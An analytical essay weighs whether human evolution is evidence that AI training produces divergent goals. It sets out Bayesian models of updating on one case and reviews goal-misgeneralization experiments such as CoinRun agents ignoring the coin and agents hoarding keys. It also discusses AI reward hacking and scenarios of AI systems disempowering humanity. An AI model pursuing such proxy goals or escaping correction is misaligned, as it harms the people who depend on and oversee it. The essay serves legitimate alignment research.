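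Pope adds that human brains do most of their learning during life. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes well over a billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while selection adjusts the species' genes once. In his view, people today are new brains that learned in the modern environment, guided by inborn rewards that aren't defined in terms of fitness, rather than ancestral humans who were moved into it. If so, the difference between ancestral and modern behaviour resembles the difference between two training runs on different data, and doesn't show what happens when one trained system meets unfamiliar conditions.

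This is a good objection to the usual story, in which evolution is training and civilization is deployment. But it doesn't cover every case. Women who took the contraceptive pill when it first went on sale in the 1960s had grown up without it, but they could still see that it would get them what they already wanted. Pope's account also doesn't refute the existence proof, because selection still produced planners whose motives differ from fitness.

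The differences MacAskill describes between evolution and AI development concern what developers can do about a problem once they know it might arise. He says that evolution wasn't trying, in any meaningful sense, to produce creatures that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent. They can watch a system's behaviour in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can shape an individual mind throughout its training and partly inspect its internal workings. They can also train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded.

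Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered with the example of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Testing the general's loyalty while his army is small may not reveal what he will do once he could win. If the ruler somehow stops him from wondering whether a coup would succeed, that change has to last until the army is large. The example shows a real limit of testing. But most generals who could attempt a coup never do, so the example establishes another possibility without showing how likely it is.

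The last of these differences is that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not give them a desire for it. Language models do have some grasp of kindness, and on this view training could strengthen that concept's influence on their behaviour.

A defender of the analogy replied that our ancestors understood grandchildren perfectly well. The number of surviving grandchildren is a good approximation to fitness, and someone who cared about nothing else would probably leave more descendants than someone with the usual mixture of wants. Yet humans didn't evolve that way. The defender found the thought of two grandchildren nicer than the thought of none, but the thought of a hundred worse, partly because of a liking for calm, and said that the desire to read books had far more effect on daily life. Having the concept was evidently not enough. The same writer suggested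 several other obstacles:

- Planning takes time and effort that an ancestral human could have spent on something more useful.
- Early humans may not have been clever enough for plans that long.
- Selection tends to adapt the machinery that already exists.
- Genes affect wants through a long and complicated chain of development.

At least the first three could also affect the training of an AI system, although AI training has only a shorter version of the long chain from genes to wants.

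The critic reasonably replied that selection could strengthen a desire for grandchildren only if people made plans based on it and carried them out, and if those plans worked better than simpler urges. An ancestor who reasoned about the next two generations might have done worse than one who just fed the baby. Genes also had to be able to adjust how much people cared about having grandchildren. The critic accepted that, with these conditions added, the theory fits the evidence about grandchildren but doesn't necessarily explain it better than rival theories. So humans may have diverged partly because they lacked a concept of fitness, but that is a weak basis for confidence that systems with the right concepts won't diverge.

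### The only case of its kind

Defenders can grant all these differences and still say that no closer case exists. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes human evolution as "the one case we have of a process creating general intelligence", and items 15 and 16 of *AGI Ruin* rely on the same point. On this view, dogs, beetles and hens don't belong in the comparison, because the danger comes from a mind that can find options its training never covered, as humans found contraception, and other animals can do very little of this.

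That is a principled reason for setting the dogs aside, but it leaves a sample of one, which can still matter. Someone who saw a new type of rocket explode on its only launch has more reason to worry about the second launch than someone who knows nothing about the first. They would also want to know what caused the explosion and whether the engineers have fixed the cause. Yudkowsky's complaint about critics who merely list differences doesn't apply to Pope and MacAskill, who say how a difference would prevent the failure.

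Human evolution may also not be the only case. If learning within a lifetime counts as outer optimization, with the brain's inborn rewards as its score, then it has produced billions of general intelligences. One commenter on *the evolution argument sucks* prefers this comparison to the evolutionary one because brains and language models both learn by prediction and reinforcement, and thinks it leads to different conclusions.

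Comparing training to a human lifetime doesn't restore the strict claim, since most people don't set out to maximize the reward signals in their brains. But the outcomes are fairly regular, since almost everyone grows up to care about food, company and what others think of them. If lifetimes are the right comparison, the lesson may be that training tends to produce goals that differ from the score in ways people can learn to predict. But all human brains start from similar genes, so they resemble repeated runs of one training method and are weak evidence about what an untried method would produce.

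It takes direct evidence about trained networks to establish whether gradient descent has already produced its own examples of divergent goals, and whether such examples make any comparison with humans unnecessary.

### Reasons to expect a repeat

Besides the human case, Yudkowsky claims to have theoretical reasons for expecting the same result again. If he does, they could supply the probability that the existence proof lacks. The human case would then illustrate the theory or serve as a check on it.

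Bensinger gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention evolution. He says that optimizing a mind for success tends to fill it with many separate drives whose combined effect happens to be success in training. Current AI systems show signs of conflicting drives, and developers' fixes tend to remove the visible symptom but leave the drives in place. He says it was a historical accident that people first noticed this problem by thinking about evolution, and that they could have worked it out from first principles.

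In Sabien's version of the argument, many different internal designs would pass the same tests, and most of them don't resemble what the programmers had in mind. Davis objects that gradient descent favours simple functions rather than choosing among these designs at random, so the number of complicated designs that would also pass may hardly matter. Sabien accepts that this bias exists and that it gives some reason for hope, but he doesn't think it is strong enough to solve the problem.

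A colleague of his at MIRI replied more precisely that the simplest solution for a network may look strange to the people who trained it. Davis himself gave the example of image classifiers, which can make mistakes that no person would make, often because they rely on patterns that seem meaningless to humans but do help to predict the right label. Their developers never meant them to use these patterns. Davis therefore sees the problem as one of choosing the right data, which researchers can study, whereas the number of possible designs would give them little to work with.

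None of this yet shows how often training produces divergent goals. To estimate that, a theory would have to specify which goals are simple for a network trained in a given way, and how often the intended goal is among them. Human evolution is also a weak test of the theory, because its supporters already knew the outcome when they formulated it. The theory would gain more support from correctly predicting which goals a new training method would instil before anyone had checked.

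### One premise among several

The remaining defence is that the human case was never supposed to establish a high probability by itself. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, argued that MacAskill had misread chapter 4 of the book in just this way. He reconstructs its argument roughly as follows:

1. The relationship between what a system is trained on and what it comes to prefer is complicated, and nobody understands it well. Evolution and a series of AI examples support this.
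2. Alignment is therefore non-trivial, and fools shouldn't attempt it.
3. Some of the complications are hard to spot, and some are hard to patch.
4. Some appear only after an AI has done a great deal of thinking and learning, or has reflected on itself and corrected itself, or has built new AIs.
5. With anything like present understanding, it is therefore unrealistically difficult to remove all the complications.

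The book says that if every complication appeared early and had an easy solution, its warning would apply only to fools who build superintelligence. On Gillen's reading, the evolution analogy supports only the modest conclusion in step 2, and the rest of the argument depends on the premises about hidden and stubborn complications. MacAskill's summary leaves those premises out. Gillen adds that the analogy concerns what a single training run will produce if nobody intervenes, whereas the differences MacAskill lists concern the whole process of AI development, in which people inspect the results and make changes. Gillen accepts that testing and interpretability could count as answers to step 3, but he thinks the odd behaviour of current models shows that present techniques aren't working well.

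Other commenters were not convinced. One asked which of MacAskill's points couldn't apply to a single training process, and thought Gillen was holding him to a standard of precision the book itself doesn't meet. The commenter said that very few readers would take the chapter to be about training without human intervention, and that if this was its subject, the book needed to explain how the lesson carries over to real development, where people examine intermediate results and adjust. Gillen replied that this mattered less in a book for non-researchers, because a reader who accepts that strange goals are hard to detect from behaviour, and that repairs often fail in new situations, can work out what follows.

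Another commenter defended MacAskill's summary on different grounds, who said the book's arguments are meant to persuade rather than prove. So if the book answers an objection to its main argument and a critic finds the answer weak, the critic can fairly say that the main argument doesn't establish the conclusion. Gillen thought this made sense.

His reconstruction improves the argument, but it also concedes a good deal. He notes that the chapter supports the claim about spotting complications only briefly, with examples, and doesn't support the claim about patching them at all. So someone could accept everything the chapter says about human evolution, believe developers will find and fix most problems, and have no reason from that chapter to expect a catastrophe. Bensinger says the main case against a race to superintelligence is in chapters 10 and 11. If so, a critic of the book's conclusion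 has to answer those chapters.

Evolution may matter in step 4 as well as step 1. Contraception is a complication that appeared late, after humans had learned enough to change their surroundings. One of Gillen's readers thought this made the analogy better than selective breeding, because an AI that now works as a helpful assistant may later have vastly more options, including taking control. The reader thought nobody could properly test how it would behave then, just as nobody could find out how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy by pretending to appoint them. The human case is still one example, so it shows that late complications can occur but not how often they do.

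The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, takes the argument of *If Anyone Builds It* to be mainly about unpredictability. As he paraphrases it, knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. It would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or that peacocks would like giant colourful tails. But this unpredictability doesn't by itself make a bad outcome likely. If you have no idea which of ten cups hides a coin, you can give each cup a one in ten chance, but only because you know there are ten cups. Similarly, an argument from unpredictability to disaster needs some account of which goals a system might acquire and how many of them would be safe. *If Anyone Builds It* gives part of one when it says that friendship and honesty are only some of the possible solutions to the problems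 they solved for humans, and that people wouldn't be happy with just any alternative.

Training may also be more predictable than If Anyone Builds It implies. The book says that evolution would almost certainly give different results if it ran again from around the jellyfish stage, and suggests that an AI's preferences might differ if developers trained it twice. Davis cites research in which networks from separate training runs were closely related, and in which models trained on different data learned internal representations so similar that one model could use another's. That doesn't prove the models would have the same goals, but it counts against assuming that training is chaotic.

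### Claims that the two sides answer

If Gillen has the book right, he and MacAskill agree about what human evolution shows. Both think that developers can't assume they will get what they train for, and neither thinks the analogy establishes that alignment is nearly hopeless. They disagree about whether developers can find and repair divergent goals before those goals become dangerous. Human evolution provides little evidence about that, because nothing in that process inspected human motives and tried to correct them.

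The critics did not invent the bolder version, however. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* summarizes the argument as going from the one known case to "Therefore, alignment doesn't happen by default." The human case supports that conclusion as a warning not to count on alignment, but not as a prediction that training will usually fail. A writer who makes that prediction can't answer the objection by saying the analogy was never meant to stand alone, unless they also supply the other premises.

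Some of the dispute is about who has to produce evidence. Sabien thinks developers should have to show that they have constrained everything that matters, and critics shouldn't have to prove that disaster is likely. If so, the possibility of disaster can be reason enough for caution, just as the hiker had reason enough not to eat a white mushroom because some are deadly. MacAskill's objection applies to the stronger claim that disaster is almost certain, not to this use of the human case.

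## How far one case can move a probability

How much the human case should raise a person's estimate depends on what they believed beforehand and how they learned of the case. A small model can quantify this. All of its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them. Anyone who disagrees with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

Let t be the rate at which outer optimization yields divergent goals. If t is 0.2, then one in five of the planning systems that such processes produce has a motive that differs from its training objective. Nobody knows t, so the model spreads belief over its possible values. It puts a credence of m on the strict claim, under which t is exactly 0, and spreads the remaining 1 − m evenly over the values from 0 to 1, which average 0.5. The expected rate is then:

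expected t = m × 0 + (1 − m) × 0.5

### Learning only that it can happen

Suppose someone learns only that at least one optimized system has diverged. This rules out the strict claim and leaves the rest of their belief evenly spread, so the expected rate becomes 0.5, which is the old rate divided by 1 − m.

The probability rises from 0.25 to 0.50 for a person who gave the strict claim even odds (m = 0.5), but only from 0.49 to 0.50 for a person who gave it one chance in fifty (m = 0.02). Showing that divergence is possible therefore changes the estimate much only for someone who took the strict claim seriously, and few people have defended that claim in writing.

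Some arguments from analogy aim only to show that a hypothesis deserves a probability too large to ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they might have inhabitants. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* distinguishes arguments of this kind from those that raise a hypothesis's probability and those that raise it past some high threshold. An argument like Reid's gives someone who already takes divergence seriously no reason to think it more likely.

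### A fair draw

We learn more from the human case if nobody picked it for the way it turned out. If we draw one optimized planner at random and find that it diverged, we should raise our estimate of the divergence rate, because high rates make that result more likely than low rates do. For example, suppose the only possible rates are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and all three are equally credible before the draw. Afterwards, their credibility is proportional to the chance each gave of drawing a divergent planner, a ratio of 1 : 5 : 9, and the expected rate rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

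With belief spread over every rate from 0 to 1, the sums become integrals over that range:

expected t after one divergence = ∫ t × t dt ÷ ∫ t dt = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

The credence m no longer appears because a divergent planner could not have occurred if the strict claim were true. This result is the simplest case of Laplace's rule of succession. After k divergences in n fair draws, the expected rate of divergence is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that the draws are independent and that all possible rates were considered equally likely beforehand.

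So a single case can be evidence about how often optimization produces divergent goals. For the person with m = 0.02, learning only that divergence is possible barely changed the probability, but a case drawn fairly raises it from 0.49 to 0.667.

### A case chosen for its outcome

Writers who want to warn people about AI don't draw their examples at random. Suppose a writer looks through N optimized planners for one that diverged, reports it if there is one, and says nothing about the others. Each candidate has a probability of 1 − t of not diverging. If they are independent, the probability that none of them diverged is (1 − t)^N, so the writer finds an example with probability 1 − (1 − t)^N. Weighting each rate by that probability gives:

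expected t = ∫ t [1 − (1 − t)^N] dt ÷ ∫ [1 − (1 − t)^N] dt

The upper integral comes to 1/2 − 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)) and the lower one to N/(N + 1). Their ratio simplifies to:

expected t = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 2))

| Candidates (N) | Expected rate after hearing of one divergent case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.542 |
| 100 | 0.505 |
| No limit | 0.500 |

The formula gives Laplace's 2/3 when there is only one candidate, because there is nothing to choose from. When there are a hundred, almost any rate would have produced at least one example, so hearing of one barely changes the estimate.

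The critics' slogan that a possibility carries no probability is exactly right if the listener gave the strict claim no credence (m = 0) and the case came from a search so wide that it would have succeeded at any rate above zero. The listener's estimate then stays at 0.5. The slogan is nearly right for m = 0.02 and N = 100, where the estimate rises from 0.49 to 0.505. It is wrong for m = 0 and a single candidate (N = 1), where the estimate should rise from 0.5 to 0.667.

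Even a chosen case is evidence against very low rates. With ten candidates to search, the writer would find an example 99.9 percent of the time if the rate t were 0.5, but only about 1 percent of the time if t were 0.001. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by about a hundred. It barely helps distinguish 0.5 from 0.9, because the writer would almost certainly find an example at either rate.

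Much of the trouble is that the writer doesn't mention the other candidates. If the writer had added that the other nine all pursued their training objectives, Laplace's rule would give (1 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.167, well below the starting point.

Medical researchers face a similar problem. *A Novel Approach to the Design and Sample Size Planning* considers animal experiments in two stages, where large effects in the first stage are more likely to go forward to the second. That selection can bias the first-stage results, so pooling them in full with the second-stage results could be misleading. To avoid discarding the first-stage results, the paper explores methods that pool the two stages when they agree well enough.

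### What else was in the running

Yudkowsky's claim that humans are the only known case means that N = 1. This is a fair reply if people chose the criterion for what counts as a case, such as general intelligence, before they looked at how the candidates turned out. It would then justify a probability of 0.667 instead of one nearer 0.5, but only for someone who started with a uniform prior.

With looser requirements, other cases also count, and they support different conclusions. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* offers dogs as a fairly reassuring case. If dogs count as a success and humans as a divergence, the estimate returns to 0.5.

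Other animals raise the probability that optimization produces divergent goals. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes octopuses, crows and elephants as impressively intelligent, although humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor, a tiny wormlike creature, at least 560 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. She presumably wanted the food, not more descendants. If such animals count as planners, their motives all diverge from genetic fitness.

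Whether people count the human case as a success or a failure also matters. Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* is alternatively titled "Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties." On that reading, humans are closer to a success.

| Cases counted | Divergences | Laplace's rule gives |
|---|---|---|
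| Humans, scored as divergent | 1 of 1 | 0.667 |
| Humans and dogs | 1 of 2 | 0.500 |
| Humans, octopuses, crows and elephants | 4 of 4 | 0.833 |
| Humans, scored as a success | 0 of 1 | 0.333 |

Someone who is 90 percent sure that humans diverged can average the first and last rows, weighted by that confidence, to get 0.633. Ninety percent seems, if anything, too low for the claim that human motives diverged, but it is much too high for the claim that the outcome for the species has diverged so far.

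The figure of 0.833 is too high because the four animals aren't independent draws. Selection built all of them through genomes, and whatever kept a genome from encoding a desire for fitness in one lineage may have done so in the others. Shulman and Bostrom similarly warn that lineages that evolved intelligence separately may all owe it to some lucky feature of their common ancestor. Four animals with a shared obstacle provide more evidence than one draw, but perhaps not much more.

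### The people who ask are products of the process

A more peculiar kind of selection arises because the people studying human evolution are human. Shulman and Bostrom discuss it for a related argument, that engineers should be able to create intelligence because blind evolution did. They object that every civilization will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, even if this happens on only one planet in 10^1000. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may therefore be weak evidence about how hard it is to evolve.

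One case is stronger evidence about a trait that observers could have done without. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 percent of planets with observers like us or on all of them. Bats and dolphins use echolocation, but we could have considered the question even if they didn't. Finding it on Earth therefore makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

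Shulman and Bostrom do not discuss goals, but their distinction also applies to them. If a species that cared only about fitness would be just as likely as one like ours to produce people who study evolution, then divergence is like echolocation, and humans are an unbiased sample. *the evolution argument sucks* gives some reason to doubt that the odds are equal, because it suggests that humans' supposedly misaligned drives led them to industrial civilization. If only divergent species get that far, then everyone who studies evolution will find that their own species diverged, however rare divergence is.

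Let q be how likely a fitness-seeking species is to produce students of evolution, as a fraction of the figure for a divergent species. Of all the species that produce such students, the share that diverged is:

t ÷ (t + q(1 − t))

With q = 1, this expression equals t, and the estimate after one case is 0.667, as before. With q = 0, it equals 1 for any t above zero, and the estimate stays at 0.5. If fitness-seekers are a tenth as likely to produce students of evolution (q = 0.1), the estimate is 0.561.

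This calculation follows what Shulman and Bostrom call the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of their kind. A rival approach adds the self-indication assumption, under which your existence also favours hypotheses with many observers. Here the number of people who find that their species diverged is proportional to t, whatever q is, so the rival approach restores the full 0.667. Shulman and Bostrom warn that it has some startling results. Even if other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as probable that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve as that it isn't, someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it isn't.

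Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the same problem arises for any set of things, not just observers, when we are unsure how one of them was selected. The formula with q fits that view, because it would apply equally well to a telephone survey that reached some households more easily than others. For anyone who starts at 0.5, the dispute is only about whether the estimate should stay at 0.5, rise to 0.667 or end up somewhere in between.

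### How far evolution's rate applies to AI

So far, t has been a single rate for all outer optimization, including both natural selection and gradient descent. This is the strongest form of the transfer premise. A more cautious version uses a probability w that AI training has the same rate as evolution, and supposes that otherwise the human case is no evidence about AI.

An even spread also poorly describes what many people believe about AI training. Someone might expect only one system in ten to diverge. A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a standard way to express a belief about a rate. Its mean is a/(a + b). Each observed divergence adds 1 to a, and each case without divergence adds 1 to b. The even spread is Beta(1, 1), which gives Laplace's rule. Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 0.10, so it can represent the one-in-ten expectation.

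If the human case were fully relevant, it would turn Beta(1, 9) into Beta(2, 9), with a mean of 2/11, or about 0.182. With a 30 percent chance that AI training shares evolution's rate, the new estimate is:

0.3 × 0.182 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.125

The case raises the estimate from 0.10 to about 0.125. If the person had the same expectations about evolution's rate as about AI training's, the human result was equally likely whether or not the rates are shared, so the 30 percent probability that they are shared doesn't change.

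Statisticians who design drug trials have several ways of discounting evidence from elsewhere. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) considers a trial in children that uses data from an earlier trial in adults with the same disease. One method mixes two sets of beliefs, much as the calculation above does. Another, the power prior, counts each outside observation as a fraction of an observation. If the human case counts as 0.3 of an observation, the estimate is 1.3/10.3, or 0.126, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

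Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues prove, however, that in many standard trial designs, borrowing outside data can't improve the chance of detecting a real effect if researchers insist on a fixed limit on false alarms. Similarly, a person who relies on the human case will be quicker to recognize divergence in a trained AI system, but also quicker to see it where there isn't any.

Choosing w is the hard part. In some fields it can be close to 1. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* describes how William Froude, a nineteenth-century engineer, learned to predict the behaviour of ships from small models. The ship and the model must have the same value of v/√(lg), where v is the speed, l the length of the hull and g the strength of gravity. A ship 25 times as long as its model has the same value when it moves five times as fast, and the resistance from the waves and eddies it creates is then 25³,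 or 15,625, times as great. Nobody has found a quantity that relates natural selection to gradient descent in this way, so w is a matter of judgement for that comparison.

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Quintin Pope gave evolution about 4 percent of the weight in thinking about how inner goals relate to training, and learning within a human lifetime about 60 percent. The rest went to other sources, including economics and current machine learning, though he later added that he had shifted a lot of weight to machine learning. His figures are shares of the evidence, not probabilities of a shared rate, but if w were 0.04, the human case would move an estimate of 0.10 only to 0.103.

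*Scheming AIs* describes changes that would make evolution a closer match. Selection would have to act directly on whole brains, and the brains would need concepts for all the goals in question. Ideally, selection would have worked this way from the beginning. A person who thinks these differences had little to do with why humans diverged can reasonably choose a higher w than Pope's figures suggest.

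It also matters when people choose w. *Bridging across patient subgroups in phase I oncology trials* uses results from animals to help plan early cancer trials in humans. Researchers set the weight for each species before the trial starts, with advice from pharmacologists. Results from other groups of patients can help them choose it, because they show how well the animal data matched what happened in people. Writers on AI have no comparable record for evolution, but they could at least choose w before asking which conclusion the human case supports.

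### Adding direct evidence

Experiments on trained networks are better evidence about AI training than human evolution is. Suppose researchers carry out 20 training runs and find divergent goals in two. With a uniform prior, Laplace's rule puts the probability of divergent goals in the next run at 3/22, or 0.136. Counting human evolution as equivalent to one more run makes three divergences in 21 cases, which raises the probability to 4/23, or 0.174.

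That is still an increase of more than a quarter, because 20 runs is a small sample. With 20 divergences in 200 runs, the human case would raise the estimate only from 0.104 to 0.108.

At partial relevance it does less, and the direct evidence changes the relevance itself. Suppose w starts at 0.3. If evolution shares the rate seen in the 20 runs, the human case had only a 13.6 percent chance of turning out divergent. If evolution has a separate rate, about which the person knows nothing, the chance was 50 percent. The human result therefore counts against a shared rate:

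new w = (0.3 × 0.136) ÷ (0.3 × 0.136 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10

The estimate for AI training is then 0.140, barely above the 0.136 estimated from the 20 runs without the human case. The same calculation would have raised w if most of the runs had diverged.

*the evolution argument sucks* compares the situation to forecasting the casualties of a particular war. Someone who knows nothing about the war might start from the average of past wars, but almost any direct evidence about this one should far outweigh that average. The post accepts that analogies as broad as evolution may have been a reasonable part of an estimate in 2005, but argues that evidence from AI systems has since superseded them. The model supports this once there are many relevant runs. However, experiments on today's systems may be imperfect evidence about much more capable ones. If so, they need their own relevance weight, and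 they reduce the human case's effect on the estimate by less.

### From divergence to catastrophe

Because t counts harmless divergences along with dangerous ones, even a good estimate of t can be much higher than the probability of disaster. Pope's preferred comparison, learning within a human lifetime, is an example. He considers humans misaligned with the reward their brains deliver, since most people wouldn't press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they loved. By that standard nearly everyone diverges, and t for human learning is close to 1. Yet he also thinks that a person who likes dogs would be very unlikely to wipe dogs out after gaining enormous power.

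A divergent system causes a catastrophe only if other things go wrong as well:

P(catastrophe) = P(D) × P(H | D) × P(U | D, H) × P(L | D, H, U)

Here D means that the system's goal diverges, H that pursuing the goal would do serious harm, U that developers fail to find and correct it in time, and L that nobody can then limit the damage. The vertical bar means "given". For someone who puts the last three probabilities at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.08, so raising P(D) from 0.10 to 0.125 raises the risk from 0.8 to 1 percent. For someone who puts each of the three at 0.9, the same change raises the risk from 7.3 to 9.1 percent. Their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about nine, even though they agree completely about evolution.

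The formula covers a single system, but companies train many. If each system had an independent 10 percent chance of diverging, the chance that at least one of ten diverges would be 65 percent. At 12.5 percent each, it would be 74 percent. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that many AI agents act in the world at once and that some misalignment is inevitable. It attributes to earlier accounts of AI risk the view that only the AI in a top lab's server room matters and that any misalignment ends in doom. If the paper is right, the human case can add little to the formula's first factor, and the risk depends mostly on whether people can contain the systems that diverge.

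Christiano writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that a rapid catastrophe from a single failure is very unlikely, because before any one system could decisively overpower humanity, other AI systems would have transformed research or killed people in more mundane ways. That lowers the last factor for this kind of disaster, but he still sees a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity.

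Small changes in an estimate can still change what someone should do. Suppose missing a divergent system would be 100 times as bad as running a test that would catch it. The test is then worth running if the chance of divergence is above 1 percent. A developer who gives the strict claim a 20 percent chance of being true, and otherwise expects a divergence rate of 1.1 percent, starts with an estimate of 0.88 percent and skips the test. Once the human case has refuted the strict claim, the estimate rises to 1.1 percent and the developer should run the test.

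Losing an assurance can matter even when the estimate doesn't cross such a threshold. Suppose the hiker who thought all white mushrooms were safe has a companion who never believed it. Hearing about destroying angels doesn't change the companion's estimate, but the hiker now has to check the mushroom before eating it. Similarly, a developer whose plan relied on the strict claim has to start testing, even if the safety team never believed the claim and hasn't changed its estimate.

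## Divergent goals found in trained AI systems

Since 2021, researchers have reported trained networks that seem to have divergent goals. One clear case would show that gradient descent can produce such goals, without assuming that what is true of evolution also holds for gradient descent. But in many of the newer cases, the system seems to pursue its score too hard, which is a different failure from humans' divergence from genetic fitness.

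### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

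This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal off-distribution (in conditions unlike those of its training) even though its training signal was correct. In every training level, running right earned the same reward as fetching the coin, just as reaching a door earned the same reward as reaching something red in the maze thought experiment.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2 percent of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and higher percentages improved it further. This is encouraging because it means a small amount of varied data can remove a coincidence from the training data, but the researchers knew which coincidence to remove because they had created it.

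In a second, less encouraging experiment, researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, so the corner was no longer a perfect guide to its location. Agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

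The closest parallel with humans comes from an agent trained on a game with keys and chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Keys had been a means to reward in training, as food was a means to fitness in human evolution.

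Langosco and colleagues themselves draw the comparison with evolution. They expect networks to learn proxies for the intended objective when these are simpler or yield reward more often. They cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who noted that an agent with limited experience or computing power often gets more of the true reward if its designers train it on a proxy. If so, a divergent motive can be a good solution during training and become a bad one only when conditions change.

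### Whether a network that runs right has a goal

The agent's training produced two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change them. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. An actor pursuing the critic's highest estimates would have stopped there, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. "Move right" therefore describes the actor's behaviour better than "reach the wall" does, and much better than "reach the coin".

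To distinguish a misdirected agent from a merely broken one, they compare two explanations of the path it takes, which they call τ. One is that an agent with some reward in view produced the path, and the other is that a device following a fixed rule did. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the true reward is low and

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

holds on average. On a small grid, they applied this to a policy that walked to the place where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. A policy that got stuck when they moved its starting point received 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

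The test measures only behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, say their definition does not require the system to represent a goal or to want to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues likewise say their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a network searches internally for whatever serves its objective. The coin agent may be reacting to its surroundings more than planning how to reach a goal.

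This example still refutes the rule that every network trained by gradient descent comes to pursue its training objective, at least if "pursue" means "competently steer toward". The outcome clearly diverges from the objective, since the agent misses rewards it could easily have collected. Saying that its motives diverge is a stretch for something this simple, but I would not say it is wrong, because the agent chooses moves that serve one end and not another.

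Shah and colleagues collected five more examples. One involved an agent that another team had trained for other purposes. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and it learned to do so by following an expert bot. When Shah and colleagues gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner and kept losing reward, although it could observe the losses. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map. Following the wrong partner looks like the result of a misdirected goal, while getting stuck is a plain error.

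In another example, an agent was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, every improvement in its chopping increased its reward, so its experience didn't distinguish "chop as fast as possible" from "chop sustainably". Then it became good enough to cut down almost everything, and its reward collapsed. The agent's own skill had changed its environment, as human technology changed ours, whereas the coin agent was moved to a new one. The agent kept learning, and after a long period of near-zero reward it learned to leave some trees standing.

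Other examples are harder to count as goals. Shah and colleagues showed a language model ten sums, each with exactly two unknown quantities that it had to ask about. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering, but the behaviour is explained equally well if the model mistakenly copied a pattern from the examples. The same doubt applies to the language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), which were trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A and learned to favour that position.

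Researchers can sometimes prevent such failures. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that trained with the coin always on the right and then generalized correctly to levels with the coin elsewhere. It kept learning in the new levels but received no reward information there. The original result therefore depends on the training method. However, the agent needed access to the unfamiliar levels, and developers may not have such access before they release a system.

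### Preferences that training did not specify

A more systematic study strengthens the case for motives. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents learned to seek a single object, and the other 96 learned to seek one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects. They tested all 276 possible pairs from a wider set that included a new colour and two new shapes, running each pair 100 times.

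The agents might have behaved erratically, since their training never asked them to choose between two unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choices as

P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, and a difference of 1 gives about 73 percent. The model works only if an agent's choices are roughly consistent, so that one which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of the rest.

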